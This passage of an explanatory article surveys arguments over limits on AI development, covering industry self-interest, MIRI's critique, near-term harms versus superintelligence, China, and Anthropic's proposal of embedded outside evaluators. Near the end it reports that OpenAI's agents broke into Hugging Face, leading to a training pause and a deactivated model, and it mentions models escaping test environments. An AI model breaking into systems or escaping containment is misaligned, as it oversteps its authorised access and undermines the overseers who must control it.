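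Company leaders who ask for limits on AI also stand to benefit from some of them. Andrew Ng has long accused large companies of using fear to keep out competitors. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts in 2026, and one of their main concerns was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Critics can also point to two details of the recent calls for limits. OpenAI helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, and Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would give companies more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The leading companies would keep their lead if every company slowed down together.

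Supporters of limits on AI can reply that the industry's leaders also have a lot to lose. Axios estimated that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a slowdown could disappoint investors. Many people who want limits have no AI business to protect. Trade unions and religious groups, for example, are among the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping people in charge of AI. AI companies' self-interest is a good reason not to let them write the rules alone, but it doesn't show that rules are unnecessary.

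Nate Soares of MIRI made the opposite criticism. He welcomed the letter as progress but thought it understated the danger in order to win signatures, and that it should have asked for the option to stop. Mowshowitz agreed that asking for this would have been more accurate but thought the letter would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop". Some signatories may therefore be more worried than the letter's mild wording suggests.

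A different complaint is that talk of superintelligence distracts from the harm AI already does. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to focus on risks of clear public concern instead of speculating about future ones. They argue that a few powerful voices have dominated the debate and made it harder for the public to take part.

In the AI Impacts survey, however, researchers worried about both kinds of danger. 86% thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of economic inequality. Some remedies would also help with both. An evaluator inside a company could report a model that leaks private data as well as one that escapes its test environment. The complaint is stronger where remedies compete for officials' time, because years spent negotiating a slowdown with China would do little about deepfakes or lost jobs.

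China is also the usual reason for not slowing down, because American companies and officials fear that if they slow down alone, Chinese developers will overtake them. The employees' letter therefore calls for an international effort, but that would require other countries to see the danger too. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. This is weak evidence, since it is one person's impression from 2025, but a government would have little reason to accept limits if its experts saw no danger.

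### What the companies have done themselves

In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to the first of his three steps without waiting for its competitors, and called on governments to require those competitors to do the same. Outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

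Placing evaluators inside a company does not limit how fast it may improve its models. Such limits were Amodei's second step, which companies can't easily take on their own because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. He acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said that the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios, and Nolan reported that it had deactivated the unreleased model involved. OpenAI was responding to its own failure, not trying to give the whole industry more time. Amodei's commitment did not include a halt to training, so new models from Anthropic would not show that he had broken it. Outsiders would need to see a company's internal schedules and unreleased models to find out whether it had slowed down.
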